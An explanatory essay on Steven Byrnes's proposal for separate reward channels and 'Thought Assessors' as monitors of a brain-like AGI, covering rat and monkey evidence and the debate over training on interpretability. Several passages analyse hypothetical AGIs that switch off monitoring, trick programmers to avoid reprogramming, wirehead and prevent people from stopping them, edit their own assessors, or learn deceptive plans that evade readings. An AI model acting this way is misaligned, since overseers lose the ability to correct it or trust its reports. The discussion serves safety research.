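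Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described an experiment that seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the test pressed the lever much more.

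Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser and open its flap. He thinks predictions about particular bodily outcomes fade within a few seconds or steps, while the prediction of overall value reaches much further. This fits an earlier study by Balleine, in which rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but then seldom opened the flap. The difference between salt and sugar water could also explain the conflicting results. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in humans seem to reach further than he had suggested.

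If Byrnes is right about the timing, the brain is a poor precedent for immediate control over long plans. The rats' separate predictions faded over a delay of seconds, and the plans that worry Byrnes could last for years. An engineered agent doesn't have to have this weakness, since the TD rule can carry every channel's value equally far back in time, but evidence that this works over long plans would have to come from machines.

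### Nineteen dopamine neurons

Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error. If the brain learns several values separately, different dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about different rewards. Millidge and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey, the only published data they knew of that could test this prediction. The monkey saw five pictures, each of which predicted a certain amount of juice or banana.

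The monkey liked the largest amounts of juice and banana best. If every neuron signalled the same total error, those that responded strongly to the picture for one of these rewards should also have responded strongly to the picture for the other. The correlation between the two responses was slightly below zero, lower than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the trials. All 19 neurons responded to how much the monkey valued the reward, and in seven the response also depended on whether it was juice or banana. Chance would produce about one such neuron at the team's threshold. Two neurons fired much less after the picture for the largest amount of banana, even though it was the monkey's second-favourite reward.

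Most of the neurons signalled a mixture of the two errors. In a simulation, the team showed that a network can still learn the correct separate values from such mixtures. But recording a single neuron would usually show a blend, so a brain that learns values separately may not have a separate place to read each one. Programmers who follow Byrnes's proposal would avoid this problem by labelling the outputs. Fruit flies come closer to that design because they have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli.

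The team calls the monkey results preliminary and says researchers need to repeat the analysis with more animals. The results also show only how the brain learns, not whether it then weights the values by need. To examine the weighting, the team turned to an experiment in which rats had eaten their fill of one of two rewards. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for that reward already produced a smaller rise in dopamine than the other lever. The model reproduces this, although the team chose its weights to fit the data.

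To match other experiments, the team also had to let need affect the speed of learning:

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αmᵢ²δᵢ

Under this rule, an animal with a food weight of 1 learns about food four times as fast as one with a weight of 0.5, and an animal with a weight of 0 learns nothing. This may save a brain energy, but programmers would have good reason not to copy it. If they switched a channel off, its predictions would stop updating and could be badly out of date when the programmers needed them again.

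### Values that interfere with each other

Even when every channel keeps learning, a change of priorities can make a channel's predictions inaccurate. Mahajan and Seymour make this criticism of Reward Bases in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, a preprint first posted in October 2025. They simulate an agent that can seek either of two juices while its priorities keep changing. As the agent pursues juice 2, it learns that its behaviour now brings little of juice 1, so the value for juice 1 falls. When juice 1 becomes important again, the agent has to relearn its value.

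Having each channel predict its own best result avoids this interference but gives totals that the agent cannot reach, such as the 18 for command and approval in the earlier example. In one of their examples, two juices have equal weight, and the agent can get at most 3.5 by going left and 4.5 by going right. Adding the separately learned values gives 5 for both, so the agent chooses at random.

Mahajan and Seymour propose changing what the agent maximises. At each step it receives its reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving:

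r − τD(π, π₀)

D measures how far the agent's policy π is from the default π₀, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Each channel learns a softened version of its best result, and the agent combines the channels with a weighted softmax, a smooth version of taking the maximum. For a certain class of problems, the combined values are exactly right for the combined reward, provided the rewards are combined by the same softmax. Byrnes's post uses a weighted sum instead. The support for the method in learning agents comes from simulations.

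The method's values do not depend on what the agent is currently doing. This keeps them stable when priorities change, but it also means that an overseer could not learn from them what the agent expects its current behaviour to lead to.

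## Whether the readings can be trusted in a capable AGI

Byrnes included the 2021 idea in an introductory series on brain-like AGI, first published in early 2022, and called it "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of interpretability. He defined real interpretability as the ability to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing, how and why. The ersatz kind answers only a fixed list of questions, such as whether a thought involves eating.

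In Byrnes's model of the brain, the Steering Subsystem relies on answers from the Thought Assessors because it cannot understand thoughts. Programmers watching an AGI would be in much the same position, so Byrnes suggests that they build one Assessor for each drive's contribution to the reward. He argues that the Assessors' scores would be informative even if nobody understood the thought and the reward was many steps away. For example, a way of thinking might be attractive because it helps with brainstorming, which helps to prove theorems, which helps to debug code, and so on through ten more links to a drive.

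In a 2021 survey of ideas for controlling AGI, Byrnes gave the example of someone throwing away a candy wrapper. The person can't tell whether the habit comes from a lifetime of social approval or from liking tidy places, but the programmers of an AGI with separate reward channels would be able to see which reward was behind a similar habit. Byrnes did not know what they should do with this information. He hoped it might be part of a safety plan, but he did not have a complete one.

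### Real-time steering

Byrnes calls the ability to change the weights of a running system "real-time steering". He emphasises that these changes affect long-term plans and deep desires as well as immediate actions, just as nausea can make even the idea of cake slightly unpleasant.

An obvious use for separate channels would be to turn off an AGI's curiosity. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of the series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes says an AGI may need a curiosity drive to become capable. But an AGI that was curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He thinks programmers could probably turn the drive off once the system was intelligent enough, but might wait too long. With separate channels, they could turn it off by setting its weight to 0.

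Overseers would still have to know when to steer the AGI. Byrnes says he is not sure how overseers should use real-time steering, because they may not know what the AGI is trying to do, whereas a driver can see the road.

Revisions in 2024 and 2026 left Byrnes's account of ersatz interpretability and real-time steering essentially unchanged. The main difference is that he now often writes "valence", his word for how good or bad a thought seems, instead of "reward" or "value". In January 2026 he deleted a nearby passage about final and instrumental preferences, in which he had suggested marking each attractive concept with a trail back to its source. For example, a trail might lead from reaching for a phone back to Twitter, and from Twitter back to an innate drive. He had come to think everything in the passage was wrong, confused or redundant. Separate channels show only the drive at the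 end of such a trail, not the steps in between.

### Good aims and harmful means

Those missing steps matter when an AGI pursues an acceptable aim by harmful means. Suppose people tell an AGI to finish a calculation by morning, but their monitoring software is slowing the calculation down. The AGI could rewrite the calculation to run faster, or it could switch off the monitoring. Both plans might score 8, entirely from the channel for following commands, in which case people could not use the channels to answer Byrnes's original question about sabotage.

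This objection follows from one of Byrnes's own examples, though he does not raise it himself. An AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open a laptop to reprogram it. It reasons that a reprogrammed version would not cure cancer, so it prefers to trick the programmer. It values the deception only because it wants to cure cancer. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, where many different goals give an agent the same reasons to avoid shutdown, gain resources and preserve its goals.

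Byrnes has since proposed Assessors that cover more than the drive. Some would score a thought's safety or helpfulness, and others would score progress on the task. A third group would have no effect on the AGI's choices and would only help programmers test and monitor it. He suggests starting this group with 30,000 Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. An overseer could then see, for example, that a plan involved "deception" even if the plan's value came entirely from obedience.

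These extra Assessors might be less accurate than the main ones. Byrnes thinks the brain's predictor of overall value has orders of magnitude more neurons than its predictor of salivation, which makes it far more accurate. He thinks ten million Assessors might add only 1% to an AGI's computation, but says he doesn't know. Many predictors that each use little computation could cover many kinds of means and still be wrong about the unusual plan that overseers most need to catch.

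Where the safety scores do affect choices, Byrnes thinks adding them up would probably be a mistake, because one huge score could make up for several terrible ones. For example, a plan with safety scores of 1, 1, 1 and 100 totals 103 and beats a plan with four scores of 20, which totals 80. If the programmers cap each score at 25, the first plan's total falls to 28 and the second plan wins. Byrnes suggests rules of this general kind, with diminishing returns or minimum acceptable scores, but has not settled on one.

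In the 2021 survey, Byrnes also explored using channels to detect a gain in power. An AGI would keep perhaps twenty value predictions for arbitrary rewards that nobody cares about, such as a reward whenever it rains. A plan that raised many of these values at once would probably make the AGI more powerful in general. The idea came from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner's work on agents that avoid changing how well they could achieve other goals. Byrnes concluded that the method did not seem to work. It would flag ordinary learning as dangerous, because studying a mathematics textbook also helps with almost any goal. He also doubted that it would stop instrumental convergence.

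### Wrong predictions about new plans

An Assessor can be inaccurate even if it is designed for the right question. Byrnes asks whether people could trust an Assessor's reading that a powerful AGI's plan almost certainly won't violate human norms. He considers this essentially the same as asking whether the AGI has inner alignment, meaning that its learned value function agrees with the reward its plans would actually bring.

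The problem is that many value functions can fit the same history of rewards. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose an AGI loses 10 points whenever people catch it in a lie, and they catch every lie it tells in training. It might learn that every lie loses it 10 points, or that a lie loses it 10 points multiplied by the probability of getting caught. Both rules fit the training rewards perfectly. If the AGI then thinks of a lie with a 5% chance of discovery, the norm channel reads −10 under the first rule and −0.5 under the second.

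More training examples would help the value function judge familiar plans, but a capable AGI is useful because it has new ideas. The value function can judge a new idea only by comparing parts of it with older thoughts, so Byrnes expects it to make the most errors on the AGI's most inventive ideas.

Byrnes uses cocaine as a human example. He has never taken it, and imagining it leaves him mostly indifferent, although he knows it would cause intense feelings. Reading about the drug hasn't changed his Thought Assessors much, but taking it would. His value function therefore gives cocaine a low score even though his brain's reward system would strongly reward it, and the low score helps keep him away from it.

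That score is wrong as a forecast of reward, but it correctly describes what Byrnes wants now. Likewise, if the AGI compares plans by the weighted sum of the channels, the channels correctly show what makes a plan attractive at that moment. But their predictions about whether the plan will actually satisfy the drive or respect a norm may be wrong. People could therefore reasonably rely on the channels to explain a choice, but not to guarantee safety.

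Perfect reward predictions would create a different danger. If an AGI could take control of its own reward signal and set it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading, an accurate value function would score that plan very highly. Byrnes warns that such an AGI would be dangerous because it would expect people to try to stop it and would have a reason to prevent them. He therefore thinks programmers should judge each update by whether it brings the AGI's values closer to what they intended, even if some reward predictions stay wrong.

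One of Byrnes's ideas for handling unfamiliar plans is a simple algorithm that detects when the AGI's learned concepts no longer fit its situation. The algorithm could give the current thought a negative score, so that the AGI drops the plan. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting these cases, but has no good answer for what should happen next. An AGI that rejects every uncertain plan may do nothing at all. He could accept this if it happened only sometimes, because the AGI could still do important work such as inventing new technology, though it would be unsuited to emergencies. But if the AGI never got anything done, he expects that programmers would reduce its caution until it became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

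The safety Assessors are also hard to train. People could label videos in which one person deceives another, but an AGI that learned to dislike Alice deceiving Bob might not dislike deceiving people itself. Byrnes has only a vague idea of how to solve this, and little hope that it would work. The alternative is to let the AGI act and have people label what it does, which brings back the confusion between lying and getting caught.

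An Assessor that has worked well for years may still fail as the AGI's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is reliably helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything is conscious. When it adapts its old values to this new belief, it may no longer value human lives above rocks. A score attached to the old concepts might not show the change.

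### Thoughts that distort their own scores

Besides these accidental errors, Byrnes sees a conflict between the part of the brain that generates thoughts and the Assessors that score them, because the two learn from different signals. The Assessors learn to predict what will happen, while the thought generator learns to produce thoughts that get high scores. Searching for high scores can lead to good plans, but it can also lead to ways of thinking that make the scores inaccurate.

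People have no direct control over the predictions of their Thought Assessors, but they have some indirect control. Byrnes remembers being yelled at by a boss and very much wanting not to cry, but he cried because his Thought Assessors predicted that it was a time to cry. He can, however, bring on tears, at least a little, by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. He thinks people can also gradually make themselves like something they hate, and he counts motivated reasoning as another example of indirect control. An AGI might find it easier to control these predictions, because it may be able to edit its own Assessors.

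It might also have a motive to do so, because an agent judges a change to its weights by the weights it has now. If it values approval and expects the change to make it stop seeking approval, allowing the change looks bad to it. Real-time steering shortens the period after a change in which the agent keeps pursuing its old aims, but it does not remove the agent's reason to prevent the change beforehand. Byrnes acknowledges that an AGI may want to take control of the steering.

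A capable AGI could interfere with its own learning. Byrnes describes the way to handle this problem as a "terrifying handoff". Early in training, the AGI lacks the right motives but is not competent enough to interfere. Later it is competent enough, so by then it must be what researchers call corrigible, meaning that it wants people to be able to correct it. Byrnes would love to make interference impossible even for a highly intelligent AGI, but does not think that is realistic.

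Byrnes gives one reason for hope. An AGI that wants to obey the law can see that keeping this desire will lead it to obey the law, so it will probably want to keep it. By the same reasoning, an AGI with a bad desire would probably want to keep that. Overseers would have the least reason to trust the readings from an AGI that already wanted to avoid correction.

### Choosing what to reward

A channel's label is only the programmers' name for a reward they wrote. Byrnes now warns that a reward button, like the one in his 2021 proposal, could produce an AGI that tortures people unless they press the button. The channel labelled "following commands" predicts button presses, so it would still score this plan highly, and its prediction could be perfectly accurate.

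Byrnes uses the term "outer alignment" for the match between the reward and the designers' intentions. He says nobody knows how to turn a 700-page book on how an AGI should behave into code that computes a reward. Dividing a badly chosen reward into parts would make it easier to see which part was driving the AGI's behaviour, but would not show what reward to use instead.

In December 2025 he called for a field of "reward function design" to work on that question. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says reinforcement learning researchers have always cared much more about how to maximise rewards than about what to reward. He credits them with a few interesting ideas, including curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a goal from someone's behaviour), but wants dozens more. He rates the research's priority at four stars out of five, or five if it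 focuses on alignment.

Byrnes draws his ideas mainly from the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also suggests that evolution built many highly specific training signals into the brain, and credits Byrnes with new insight into how the brain trains itself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses human social instincts as a starting point for an AGI's motivations and considers which to keep or leave out.

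These instincts differ from the rewards in most reinforcement learning, which depend only on what an agent does or what happens in the world. Byrnes calls those rewards "behaviorist" and believes they always lead to badly misaligned AGIs. He thinks the only hope is a reward that also depends on what the AGI is thinking. Thought Assessors are one way to supply that information, so readings first meant for people to inspect an AGI would become part of its training.

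### Feeding the readings back into reward

Many AI safety researchers consider this a serious mistake. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train an AI only on its final output, because if they also train on their method of inspection, the AI learns to defeat that method and the developers lose it when they most need it.

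Byrnes responded in February 2026 with *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees completely with their argument and thinks the straightforward version of the technique is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he believes the human brain does something similar. People feel compassion when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so a belief in the learned world-model must be able to trigger reward.

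His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, a thought consists of beliefs b₁ to bₙ, and desires are the learned numbers that turn those beliefs into a score:

score = d₁b₁ + … + dₙbₙ

Suppose b₁ is 1 when a person believes that a friend is in pain, and d₁ is −5. Reward may change the −5 to −3, so that the friend's pain matters less to the person. Reward does not directly change the belief, which the brain learns by predicting what it will see and hear. So if an interpretability system reads the beliefs and affects the reward, the reward changes the desires but puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable.

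A commenter asked why this counted as "interpretability." Byrnes replied that he meant any system that takes in a model's internal activity and outputs one or more numbers, even a team of researchers who study each step for a week. He agreed that no sharp line separates such a system from an extra output on the network. His argument therefore also applies to Thought Assessors.

On February 13, Byrnes added a footnote saying that he had oversimplified. In his design, reward strengthens the plans that lead to it, although it does not create new beliefs. If the AGI happens to come up with a deceptive plan that the readings miss, and the plan earns reward, the AGI becomes more likely to repeat it. It could also reach such a plan gradually, through partial versions that earn some reward. Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than training a language model the same way.

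The 2021 proposal already includes this kind of learning, because the channels' combined error trains the policy. Assessors whose readings only people see do not contribute to that error, which is a good reason to keep some assessors out of the total. But if programmers kept changing the reward until those readings looked good, they would bring back some of the pressure.

Another commenter suggested that the brain's readings may be unusually robust because people need an accurate picture of others' feelings for many purposes. Byrnes answered that they are not very robust even in people. A person can understand how someone else feels and have no emotional reaction, so an accurate belief does not guarantee that the reward system will respond. Someone else thought the scheme might work for simple spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that the brain has anything like it for caring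 about other people's mental states. Byrnes accepts that the approach may not be viable.

The argument has since been extended to the systems developers build today. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, calls training on interpretability "dangerous territory" but also the most promising way to align deep learning systems. It rejects some versions outright, including training a model's written reasoning to look good. Further posts followed in April and July, the July one titled *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*.

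Language models lack the separation that Byrnes's defence depends on. One commenter on his post proposed creating it with gradient routing, a method that limits which parts of a network a training signal can change. Developers would let rewards based on interpretability change only the parts responsible for desires. The commenter did not know whether a language model has such parts, whether developers could create them without reducing the model's capability, or whether the training would still indirectly make the readings unreliable.
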